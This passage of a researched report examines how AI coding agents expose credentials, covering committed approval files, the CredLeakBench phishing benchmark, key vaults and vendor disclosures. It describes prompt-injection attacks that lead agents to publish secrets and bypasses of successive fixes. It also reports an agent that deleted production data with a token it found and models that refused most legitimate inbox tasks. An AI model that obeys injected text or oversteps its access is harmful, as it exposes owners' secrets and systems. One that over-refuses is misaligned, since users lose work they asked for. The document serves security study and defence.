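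A repository's owner can rewrite its history, but not the history of other people's forks. Apiiro found 211 forks, made from 74 repositories, that still held the same secrets. After Chen and colleagues reported their results, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a skill's own code contained a credential, but removed credentials survived in more than 50 independent forks. Deletions in the original don't automatically carry over to a fork, and the fork's owner may not know there is anything to delete.

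Published packages are even harder to clean up. Developers share JavaScript code through npm, a public registry, and npm builds each package from the project's folder. Unless the developer excludes the `.claude` folder or lists exactly which files to include, the approval file can be published with the package, and npm gives no warning. So a developer who publishes from a laptop can release the file even when git has correctly left it out.

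Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 new or updated npm packages. The security company found the approval file in 428 of them, and 33 files in 30 packages contained credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these "live credentials", but Lakera's account doesn't make that claim, and its list includes test logins for developers' local accounts.

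By these figures, one in 13 of the files on npm contained a secret, compared with Apiiro's one in 93 on GitHub. The difference may be partly due to definitions, since Apiiro counted a password only if it appeared with a publicly reachable address. Lakera's number is also small, but its findings are serious because they included tokens for publishing to npm. Lakera describes published npm packages as permanent and advises developers to treat any credential in one as compromised from the moment of publication.

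### Who answers for each copy

The three questions about accountability have different answers in different places.

| Where the password is | Who could have kept it out | Who should have known the risk | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval file | The engineer, and Anthropic through the file's design | Anthropic, and the engineer once they had seen the file | The engineer |
| Model's context | The engineer, skill authors and the tool vendor | The tool vendor and skill authors | The engineer can end the session, but only the model's host can delete copies on its servers |
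| Logs | The workflow team and the tool vendor | The workflow team | Whoever controls the log |
| Chat transcripts | The tool vendor, and anyone who commits them | The tool vendor | The engineer, on their own machine |
| Agent memory | Whoever wrote or approved the note | The engineer | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Version history | Whoever committed the file, and the vendor if its agent helped | The person who reviewed the commit | The repository's owner |
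| Published package | The package's maintainer, and Anthropic | The maintainer, and Anthropic by April 2026 | Nobody, once others have downloaded it |
| Other people's copies | Whoever first made the password public | The same person | Each copy's owner |

Removing a copy doesn't undo what someone has already done with the password. Changing the password makes all the copies useless at once, but only the payroll company can do that.

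The approval file is the most disputed case. The engineer saw the command, could have approved it for one use only, and could have kept the password out of it. Someone later added the file to a shared repository, although its name includes the word "local". The payroll company can reasonably expect its staff to avoid these ordinary lapses in handling secrets.

But the engineer may not have known that the file contained a password. "Don't ask again" sounds like it only turns off prompts, and Lakera notes that most developers never open the file. The developer behind ironPeak, a security blog, had approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, and found out only later that he had committed the file with his secrets in it. Scanning for secrets doesn't reliably catch the mistake either. IT Post reports that of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the widely used scanners gitleaks and TruffleHog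 detected 564 and 643 respectively, and both missed 215. Scanners mostly look for the distinctive formats of known keys, so they can miss a password inside a command if it looks like any other word.

Anthropic had much better information than individual developers, who could easily miss the risk. TechSpot reports that a user described the problem in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025 and that others followed with related reports. The tracker automatically closed all of them after 60 days without activity, and Anthropic had not fixed the problem. Lakera's findings were public by April 2026. By November, Anthropic had had more than a year to learn of the risk, and only Anthropic could change the default for everyone.

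Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, responded on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. He acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands, IT Post reports, and said the team was looking into prevention. He also said the problem arose when "the files were manually created and checked in". The 539 repositories with a commit co-authored by Claude cast doubt on that as a general explanation, but they don't disprove it, because a co-author line doesn't show whether a person told Claude to include the file.

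Cherny recommended auto mode, in which other models decide whether to allow an action, so developers have fewer prompts to approve. When another commenter pointed out that sensitive commands could still end up in the settings files, Cherny called it a "good catch". His team was also considering a basic secret scan inside Claude Code, which might miss some of the passwords that existing scanners miss. Neither IT Post nor Cornelißen reported a release date for a fix, and Anthropic's documentation still describes approvals as rules saved in the same settings file. A future fix could keep new passwords out of that file, but it would not remove the copies already in repositories, forks and packages.

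## Can the model be relied on to keep a secret?

Claude Code's approval file can store a password whichever model is in use, but in many other leaks the model's behaviour matters. For example, how the model reacts to a stranger's bug report partly determines whether the labelling agent can be made to post its publishing token in a comment, and the model's developer can train it to refuse. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how reliable such caution is, by testing whether seven models would give account details to fake websites.

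### Passwords and fake login pages

The researchers invented passwords, identity records and payment details for 15 fictional services, such as banks and health providers. The agents could open web pages, submit forms and, in some tests, reply to emails. Half of the tests led to a phishing page, which collects credentials under false pretences, and the other half led to the service's genuine page. Each phishing page had a detectable fault, such as a misspelled address or a warning that the site's security certificate was invalid.

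In the "directed" setting (512 tests), the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in to a service. In the "autonomous" setting (256 tests), the agent has the details of every account, but the user only asks it to sort an inbox. One of the emails is either a phishing message or a genuine request from a service, and the agent must decide how to handle it.

The leak rate is the share of phishing tests in which the agent submitted at least one piece of account information. The researchers measured this from a record of what the agent actually sent, so an agent could not improve its score by saying that it had been careful. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine tests in which the agent submitted no form, whether it openly refused or simply did something else. Six of the models scored as follows:

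| Model | Leak rate, directed | False refusals, directed | Leak rate, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

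The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the highest leak rate in the directed setting, at 76.7%. Every model leaked in both settings.

### What caution cost Opus 4.8's users

When users asked Opus 4.8 to log in, it leaked in 80 of the 256 phishing tests and left 17 of the 256 genuine tasks undone. When they asked it to sort an inbox, it leaked in only two or three of 128 phishing tests but left 113 of 128 genuine requests undone. The model and its training were the same in both settings, so the lower leak rate doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 had become better at recognising phishing.

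The researchers also report "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of phishing tests without a leak and the share of genuine tasks completed. Opus 4.8 scored 81.1% in the directed setting and 54.9% in the autonomous one. An agent that never submitted anything would score 50%. Someone who relied on Opus 4.8 to handle account notices in their inbox would still have to deal with nearly all of them personally, and might miss a deadline by assuming the agent had done it.

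The 88.3% includes some reasonable caution, though. The user had asked the agent to sort emails, and many people would want it to check with them before sending a password anywhere. An agent that left a genuine request for its owner would still count as falsely refusing. But Sonnet 5 had the same autonomous leak rate as Opus 4.8 and completed about three times as many genuine tasks, which suggests that a model can be more useful without leaking more.

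The directed leak rate also depends on what counts as a leak. In some tests the agent had the right address but an unencrypted connection, so others on the network could have read what it sent. Opus 4.8 submitted information in 90.6% of these tests, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelled address. Excluding the unencrypted cases lowers its directed leak rate to about 23%.

Ahmed and colleagues tried two ways to make the agents safer. When the user's request had a cautious tone, GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, but its completion rate for genuine tasks fell by 46.9 points. When the agent instead received the service's official address and an instruction to compare it with the link, leaks fell by almost as much, from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the completion rate rose by 23.4 points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures when given this information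 and instruction. Training can teach a model to compare addresses, but someone still has to supply the right address, especially for a company's internal systems.

A further set of tests measured "recovery", in which an agent avoids the phishing link and completes the user's task through a trusted address. A case counted as a recovery only if the correct password reached the genuine service and no account information reached the fake one. GPT-5-mini had the highest recovery rate, at 27.7%. It leaked in another 10.4% of cases and did neither in the remaining 61.9%. Opus 4.8 neither leaked nor recovered in any of these tests.

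### How far the results apply to pipelines

The agents in *CredLeakBench* had no files to read and no command line, so we can infer little about a pipeline from the exact rates. Newer models may also do better. The labelling agent rarely has a reason to enter a password on a web page, because the software around it can pass the repository token to GitHub. Its maintainers could therefore forbid it from ever revealing a credential and lose almost nothing, whereas a personal assistant that followed the same rule couldn't log in to anything. The benchmark is harder than a pipeline in that respect but easier in another, because every phishing page had a detectable fault, while a job's log may look the same to an agent whether or not outsiders can read it.

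Agents rarely checked where they were sending information unless someone prompted them to. This is probably the result that carries over best to pipelines, where an agent has to make a similar judgement when it posts an error report or uploads a file.

A low leak rate is also less reassuring when strangers can keep trying. If an agent leaked in 1.8% of attempts and every attempt were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success by the 39th issue and an 84% chance by the 100th. Real attempts aren't independent, because the maintainers might notice and block the attacker, and the attacker might learn from each failure.

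Leak rates in real repositories also don't show whether the model can be relied on to keep a secret. GitGuardian found a secret leak rate of 3.2% in commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% across all public commits. It cautions against blaming the tool for the gap, because developers still decide what to push. Claude Code users may also work on different kinds of projects, such as ones that connect to more outside services and need more keys.

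### The missing configuration file

A coding assistant can expose a password even when no one tries to deceive it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to programs, and leaked live passwords.

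The news site TechRadar published this account on 22 November 2026 and tagged it with NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout. The story therefore appears to come from NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in it. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described AI Scout as a way for companies to see their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place.

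TechRadar's summary doesn't say who could see the passwords. If they stayed within the assistant's session, they might still count as leaked under Chen and colleagues' broad definition, but an outsider couldn't necessarily have used them. Another version of the headline describes an assistant that admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. This may or may not be the same incident.

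The agent's admission is weak evidence, since a model can give a mistaken account of its own actions. *CredLeakBench* avoided this by recording what the agents submitted. An apology also does little to prevent the next leak, because an agent usually starts a new session with no memory of the last one unless the software has saved a note. TechRadar says agents "lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings".

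A model developer could train the assistant to stop and ask when a file is missing, but the assistant could reach the passwords because of how someone had set up the computer. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, explains that conventional security advice favours environment variables because they keep secrets off the disk. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs on the machine. But an agent that can run commands can list the variables, and it may also find credentials that other command-line tools have saved on disk in predictable places.

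### Keeping the key away from the model

The alternative is to design the system so that the model never sees the secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes such a design. ("Tokens" are the pieces of text that a model processes.) The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product they tested.

They divide the exposure of a credential into five stages. In the labelling example, these could look like this:

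| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | A maintainer pastes the publishing token into the agent's instructions |
| 2. Propagation | The software copies it into session history, logs and error messages |
| 3. Trigger | A stranger's issue, or an ordinary mistake by the model, leads the agent to reveal or misuse it |
| 4. Execution | The agent or a thief uses it to publish a release |
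| 5. Persistence | It keeps working outside the pipeline until someone cancels it |

Most training against leaks targets the third stage. Kenney and colleagues argue that system builders can eliminate the first two by design, because a key that never enters the model's context or the agent's machine can't be copied from either.

Their design keeps each key in a vault with the address of the service it belongs to. The agent receives only the name of this entry, which the paper calls a connector. If the agent needs information from GitHub, the model chooses the GitHub connector and prepares a request without a key. A separate component then adds the key, but only if the request is going to the address stored with it. The agent gets GitHub's answer without ever holding the key. The principle isn't unique to Corvic. In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026),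 Vinay Thakker of KloudStax discusses access controls that include credential proxies, which work in a similar way.

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault on 27 September 2026 with two experiments in Corvic's isolated Python environment. One used a GitHub connector and the other a connector for FRED, an economic-data service. Together, the experiments included 16 security checks, and the researchers specified the expected result of each beforehand.

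A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no key. This confirmed that the machine had network access, which mattered because a disconnected machine would also have leaked nothing. The researchers then looked for credentials where an agent might find them, but there were none in the 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 common credential files they checked for existed. Three websites that repeat whatever they receive showed no sign of the key. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it lacked authentication, which indicated that the vault had not sent it the GitHub key.

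All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault added the key to the request's header and FRED expected it elsewhere in the request. No key leaked, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks. The failure still matters because an engineer facing a broken connector might paste the key into the agent's instructions to finish the task.

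Sixteen checks on the makers' own product can't establish that the vault is secure. The researchers ran a fixed list of probes instead of having an attacker try to mislead an agent, and they did not test what happens if a service redirects a request or an attacker controls the approved service. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system with a vault.

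### Misusing a key the agent can't read

If the maintainers of the code library move the labelling agent's publishing token into a vault, a stranger's issue can no longer make the agent post the token in a comment, because the agent no longer holds it. But the issue might still lead the agent to publish a harmful release. The agent would send the request through the connector, and the vault would add the token as it does for any other request to that address.

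Kenney and colleagues liken this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Their risk scores, which are based on judgement rather than measurement, reflect the limits of the vault. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They estimate that the vault lowers the risk posed by a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk posed by prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and by a connector with too much access only from 20 to 15.

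In a case described by the NHI Management Group (NHIMG), an agent hit a credential error, searched its workspace, found a token and used it to delete production data. The platform accepted the request because the token was valid, and nothing checked whether the deletion made sense for the task. Storing the token in a vault would have kept the agent's search from finding it, but would not by itself have stopped the agent from deleting the same data through a connector with permission to delete it.

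Misuse through a vault is still easier to stop than theft. Once the maintainers disable the connector, the agent can't use it, whereas a thief with a copy of the token can keep using the token until the maintainers revoke it. To limit what the agent can do before the connector is disabled, Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, fixed checks outside the model on what each request does, and human approval for actions such as deleting data or publishing.

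### The model developer's share

Model developers can make leaks much less likely. In the directed tests, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7% across models with the same tools, so a team's choice of model matters. Training can also teach a model to check destinations, recognise credentials in ordinary-looking files and ask for help when something is missing. Developers should publish false-refusal rates alongside leak rates, because a model can avoid leaks by refusing every task.

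Most of the responsibility for preventing leaks still lies with whoever builds the system around the model, which in a pipeline means the tool vendor and the workflow team. They can keep a key where the model can't read it, even if the model is careless or a stranger has misled it. In most pipelines this barely limits the agent, which may need to use a credential but rarely needs to read one. The model developer bears more of the responsibility when the agent has to see secrets to do its job, as when the payroll engineer asks why a configuration file containing a password doesn't work.

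Security teams already take a similar approach to people. A trusted employee can cause a leak by accident, so companies limit what even well-meaning staff can reach. McDaniel (2026), who writes for GitGuardian, points out in *AI Insider Threat* that CISA, NIST and CERT, three US sources of security guidance, define an insider threat by access rather than intent. McDaniel recommends isolation, fixed checks and careful handling of credentials for agents too.

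## What have vendors answered for when their tools or defaults failed?

A tool vendor decides how to isolate an agent's tools, who may start the agent by default and what to tell users about the risks. Five disclosures, the earliest reported in July 2025 and the latest presented in August 2026, exposed failures in these areas at Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI. The vendors fixed most of the defects, some within a week, and in several cases paid the researchers bug bounties, but they were much less consistent about telling users.

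### Defects only the vendor could fix

The flaw that Microsoft reported in Claude Code's GitHub action, described earlier, bypassed a protection that removes secrets from the environment of any command the agent runs. The action applies this protection if a workflow team lets people without write access start the agent. Microsoft made sure the protection was active, but the file-reading tool ran outside it, and GitHub's automatic secret scanner didn't catch the Anthropic key as it leaked. Anthropic fixed the flaw in six days.

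Anthropic had built this protection for users who let strangers start an agent, and those users had no practical way to discover the gap. That weakens any reply from Anthropic that they accepted a risk. Microsoft's researchers spent an hour probing the action with an AI model and found nothing. They succeeded only after giving a model the action's source code.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), by a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes a wider gap in the same action. The gap involved GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own names. Anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. Anthropic's permission check let every app through regardless of its access, as if the repository's administrators must have installed it. One of the action's two modes also checked that the user was human, but the other, which runs a fixed instruction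 from the workflow file, did not.

A stranger could therefore start an agent meant for trusted people and obtain a token that could change the project's code. Anthropic ran such a workflow in the repository where it develops the action, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use the action. Anthropic fixed the flaw in January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report. It rated the findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800, including a bonus for finding ways to bypass its later fixes.

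In November 2025, Anthropic's *Security* documentation page for the action stated that GitHub Apps and bots could not trigger it by default, which was untrue in one of the two modes. Even a careful team that read the page would not have learned of the risk, so the team can hardly have accepted that risk.

The default now matches the documentation, but users can still choose to admit all bots. A later version of Anthropic's *Security* warns that the action doesn't check the permissions of bots admitted this way, so anyone may be able to create an app that starts the agent. OpenAI instead removed part of this choice. According to OpenAI's *Security*, users of its Codex action must list each custom bot by name, because the setting doesn't accept a wildcard that would admit them all.

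### The official example

The day after Anthropic fixed the permission check, RyotaK reported a problem in an example workflow that Anthropic had published for users to copy. The workflow labelled new issues and let anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation marks this option "RISKY" and reserves it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as one that can only write issues.

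The example had those limited permissions, but RyotaK still found it unsafe, so teams that followed both the example and the advice beside it were exposed. By default, the action published a summary of the agent's work, where an outsider could read any secret the agent had included. The runner has to hold an Anthropic key, which is valuable in itself. Permission to write issues also covers editing other people's issues, so a stranger who obtained the workflow's token could alter a maintainer's issue and mislead a second agent that had permission to push code.

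This took much longer to fix than the permission check. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, restricted a command that could send data out, began removing secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, and made the action ignore text edited after the run began. RyotaK lists several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April 2026. On 17 February, while this work was under way, attackers exploited a similar configuration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. RyotaK doesn't say whether Cline had copied Anthropic's example, but reports that many other repositories had inherited the problem from that example.

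Anthropic could correct its example and strengthen the action, but it couldn't edit the copies in other people's repositories. It therefore shares responsibility for those copies with the maintainers, though not equally. A maintainer who copies an official example reasonably assumes that the vendor has considered its security, and this example included a comment that the open setting was necessary for people without write access to create issues. After reporting around 50 flaws to Anthropic that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system, RyotaK now advises against using the setting at all.

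### "Trusted input only"

Anthropic relied on a similar warning in the "Comment and Control" case. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes attacks on three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan found the first flaw alone and worked with Johns Hopkins University researchers to test the same idea on other agents. In all three attacks, text written by an outsider on GitHub led the agent to publish credentials there. Anthropic's agent, which checks pull requests for security holes, posted the credentials as one of its findings.

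Guan reported that flaw in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the method could also expose GitHub tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and in November it paid him $100. Anthropic blocked one command and updated the security advice in its documentation. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the attack still works in principle because the agent keeps far more access than a reviewer needs, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

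Anthropic said its GitHub action for security reviews "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The page that introduces the action, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, gives the same warning and adds that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs". The page also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before any workflow runs on an outside contributor's pull request.

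The warning is clear, and the workflow printed above it is safer than it may look because it uses GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` event, which gives no secrets to a stranger's fork of a public repository. Guan acknowledges this protection and says the danger is in repositories that have given such runs access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`. Anthropic's own use of the tool also fits the limit it set. *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes how the tool found a flaw in a system that an engineer had built to manage internal credentials, which Anthropic says it "promptly fixed".

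But limiting a security reviewer to trusted changes is odd, since changes from strangers most need a security review. The same page describes the review as running whenever a pull request opens, so a busy maintainer could easily take it for a tool that screens outsiders' work. The timing also weakens the defence. Guan describes the security advice as part of Anthropic's response to his report, so teams that had already installed the tool may never have seen it in that form. And a warning about trusted input doesn't explain why a reviewing agent could run almost any command, when Anthropic could have restricted its tools without making the reviews worse.

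### Who decides which projects to trust

Vendors also say that users decide which projects to trust. An agent working on a project has to read its files and often run its code, and running a stranger's code is risky with or without an agent. Check Point, a security company, tested how much say Claude Code gave users in that decision.

Claude Code reads a settings file from the project's repository, so anyone who can commit to the project can change the file. Before starting, Claude Code asks the developer whether to trust the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) report in *Caught in the Hook* that this question used to mention executing files "with your permission". They expected a further request before anything ran, but commands from the settings file ran as soon as they agreed to trust the project.

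Anthropic replaced the question with a clearer warning. The researchers then found that another setting in the same file made commands run before the developer had answered. A third flaw made Claude Code send the developer's Anthropic key to an address named in the file, also before the developer had answered. A stolen key could expose colleagues' work too, because all keys in a workspace can access the files stored there.

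By the vendors' own principle, Anthropic was clearly responsible for the last two flaws, since a user can't decide whether to trust a project if the software acts first. Anthropic repaired them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Responsibility for the first flaw is closer to shared, because the developer did agree to something, and Anthropic's repair explained the decision better but still left it to the developer. The three repairs took 36, 19 and 61 days. Anthropic published a notice about each flaw within a month of repairing it.

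In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents treat one approval of a folder as approval of every later change to it, whoever makes the change. All three closed the reports. According to Antunovic, in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is by design. The design has a practical justification, since developers who had to approve every change would probably stop reading the requests. But the request itself often encourages a quick yes. Adversa AI studied agents from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub, and Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that each agent asks once. In most cases "yes" is already selected, so pressing Enter is enough.

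A pipeline usually runs with nobody present to decide whether to trust a project folder, so the vendor's default applies. According to Google's advisory (a public notice about a flaw and its repair), listed in OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder when it ran unattended. It then loaded settings from that folder, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed change. In one mode, Gemini CLI also ignored the finer details of the user's list of permitted commands, so a workflow team that had allowed a single harmless command had in effect allowed all of them.

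Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Its update, published on 24 April 2026, requires the workflow team to declare that it trusts a folder, and Google told all users of its GitHub action to review their workflows. The company accepted that the change would stop some existing workflows from working properly, but teams can no longer rely on the dangerous default without knowing it.

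Anthropic's GitHub action had a comparable default. Check Point's second flaw concerned approval for the helper programs that a project can configure Claude Code to start. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code in September 2025, but NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the action approved all such programs automatically, including those from an outsider's pull request. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, adds that someone with privileged access first had to start the action, for example by commenting. That person chose to run an agent on the pull request, but Anthropic's default caused the outsider's programs to run as well.

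### Is prompt injection a bug?

GitHub first closed Guan's report on Copilot as "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict. Google paid Guan and his colleagues $1,337 for the Gemini flaw. It added cautionary wording to the agent's instructions, SecurityWeek reports, and left the agent's tools unchanged.

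Such responses rest on the argument that prompt injection is a property of language models, so there is no bug to repair. The Next Web describes injection flaws as more like emergent model behaviour than coding errors, with only partial remedies. This is a serious argument. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that the weakness will ever disappear, and Anthropic tells Claude Code users that no system is "completely immune to all attacks". If every successful injection counted as a product defect, the list of defects would never end, and most would have no repaired version for users to install.

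In these disclosures, ordinary software failed to contain the model after it was misled. The failures at Anthropic, GitHub and Google were much alike. Each vendor removed secrets from the environment of the commands an agent could run, but left them in another program on the same machine, where the agent could still reach them.

Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. The agents ran with their default configurations, so these were the conditions in which vendors could least easily blame their users for a failure. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged obtained secrets from these repositories and presented the full details at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

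Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's action, each after the company had fixed the previous one. First, a series of 23 checks approved a command that ran a program of the attacker's choice. Anthropic then removed the agent's command line, but Meged got secrets out through file-reading commands that needed no approval. The third flaw was that Anthropic had let Claude Code fetch anything without asking from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models. This included the parts of the site that outsiders control, so a misled agent could use these requests to pass secrets to one of those outsiders.

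Google's flaw was the automatic trust described above, which a second company, Pillar Security, had also reported. At OpenAI, the two stages of a Codex workflow shared a folder. The first stage could leave instructions in a file, and the second, which had more access, treated them as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as a source of untrusted input. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports Novee's warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

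Neither Witts nor Underhill gives a number for those organisations, and a vendor's repository may differ from a typical customer's. Novee's results still count against the claim that only careless users are at risk, because the vendors' own engineers had not noticed the danger in settings their companies had chosen. Meged advised users to "Read the defaults, not the documentation."

When vendors argue that injection can't be cured, they also give a reason to hold them responsible for their defaults. A company that knows its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions should choose defaults that limit what a misled model can do, such as whether it can read a key, run an unlisted command or contact an outside site.

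### What a missing CVE costs users

None of the three vendors in the Comment and Control case issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web. Automated scanners therefore had nothing to match, and security teams had no CVE number to track the flaws by.

The vendor did announce the Hugging Face flaw, which received the number CVE-2026-54316. Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2026) listed it on 21 June 2026, four days after its disclosure, with the affected versions and an instruction to upgrade to version 2.1.163. A team whose scanner used Snyk's list could learn of the flaw without reading security news.

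Google's April advisory on the Gemini CLI flaw had no CVE number. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) dates the publication of CVE-2026-12537 to 24 June, two months later. Five days after that, the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council issued its own warning, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), which identifies the flaw by its CVE number. This one warning doesn't prove that the CVE number prompted it, but it suggests that an advisory alone doesn't reach everyone.

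Some users receive a fix even if nobody announces it. Anthropic's suggested workflow for the security reviewer always uses the tool's current code, and Google's action installs the latest Gemini CLI unless the user has chosen a version. Users who pinned their workflow to one version don't get the fix automatically. They may have had good reason to pin it, because the Trivy attack spread through altered version labels, which gave cautious teams a reason to prefer an exact copy that nobody else can change. Without an announcement, such a team could keep running a flawed version for longer than a less careful one.

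An automatic update also doesn't protect a key that has already leaked. If an agent could have exposed a key for several months, the team needs to search its logs and public comments, and probably replace the key. The vendor knows about the flaw but can't replace most of its customers' credentials, and the customers don't know that they need to. With Anthropic's security reviewer, about six months passed between Guan's report and his public account. As far as the public record shows, only the vendor and the researcher knew about the risk during that time, so a team can't fairly be blamed for not acting on it.

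The vendors could have published a plain notice telling users to limit the agent's tools and check for exposed keys. A vendor might hesitate to do so because an advisory also shows attackers where to look, especially if the repair is incomplete. The Next Web attributes the silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents. Anthropic's security review tool also has no numbered releases, so a CVE could not have named a safe version in the usual way. But Guan was able to identify the exact change that contained Anthropic's repair, and Anthropic could have done so too.

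The later CVEs also weaken the view that prompt injection doesn't fit the CVE system. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) states that an attacker must first get untrusted content into Claude Code's context, so the flaw depends on injection. The entry records the pre-approved website as the defect and names the version that fixed it. A vendor can disclose a failed boundary in this way without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

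A CVE would not help in every case. The weakness in OpenAI's two-stage workflow, like PromptPwnd, was in the workflow's design rather than in one version of a product, so clear documentation may be the best way to announce it. Google's flaw is partly similar, because the update fixes the software but users still have to decide which folders each workflow should trust.

### A changing but uneven practice

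Anthropic published an advisory and two CVEs for Check Point's findings before Guan's work became public, so it never had a general policy of silence. It has since announced flaws in its GitHub action too. Vulners' *CVE-2026-47751* dates the GitHub advisory about the automatically approved helper programs to 10 June 2026, almost four months after Tenable's report. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) dates the CVE record to 16 July. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as Head of Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Community.

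It is still hard to predict which flaws Anthropic will announce. Microsoft reported a defect that, like the Hugging Face flaw, let a misled agent reveal secrets. Anthropic fixed Microsoft's finding seven weeks before the record of CVE-2026-54316 appeared, yet neither Microsoft's account nor RyotaK's mentions a CVE. Severity doesn't explain the difference, because the Hugging Face flaw scored 6.0, lower than both RyotaK's findings and the critical flaw in the security reviewer.

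Published notices can also be wrong or disagree. The official record lists version 1.0.74 of Anthropic's action as the fix for the helper-program flaw, while Tenable lists 1.0.78. Upgrading to 1.0.78 is the cautious choice, but a team running 1.0.75 that had read only the official record would see no reason to upgrade.

New flaws keep appearing in the same places. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 of the action. Anthropic rated it high severity. The action checked the permissions of the person who triggered it and separately excluded comments written after the trigger, but the two checks referred to different events. The second check resembles the protection Anthropic added after RyotaK's report, so that earlier fix may need further work.

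The table compares the five disclosures, with separate rows when a disclosure covered several products or problems. It includes only repairs and announcements, because compensation depends on law and on contracts that may limit what a vendor owes.

| Disclosure | Boundary that failed | Who could fix it | Time from report to repair | What users were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point: Donenfeld and Vanunu on Claude Code | A project's settings file could act before the developer had made an informed choice | Anthropic | 36, 19 and 61 days | One advisory and two CVEs |
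| GMO Flatt: RyotaK on the permission check | The check accepted any GitHub App | Anthropic | 4 days | RyotaK's article, more than four months after the repair |
| GMO Flatt: RyotaK on the example workflow | Strangers could start an agent that held a key and a token | Anthropic for the example, each team for its copy | Several rounds, until April 2026 | A general warning in the documentation, then RyotaK's article |
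| Microsoft on Claude Code's GitHub action | The file-reading tool ran outside the isolation for commands | Anthropic | 6 days | Microsoft's report, which mentions no CVE |
| Comment and Control: Guan on three agents | Agents that read strangers' text could also reach credentials and publish them | Anthropic, Google and GitHub | Partial repairs by Anthropic and Google; GitHub was exploring further limits | Updated documentation from Anthropic; no CVEs or advisories from any of the three |
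| Novee on Claude Code | Checks and advance approvals allowed more than Anthropic intended | Anthropic | Three successive repairs | CVE-2026-54316 for the last flaw |
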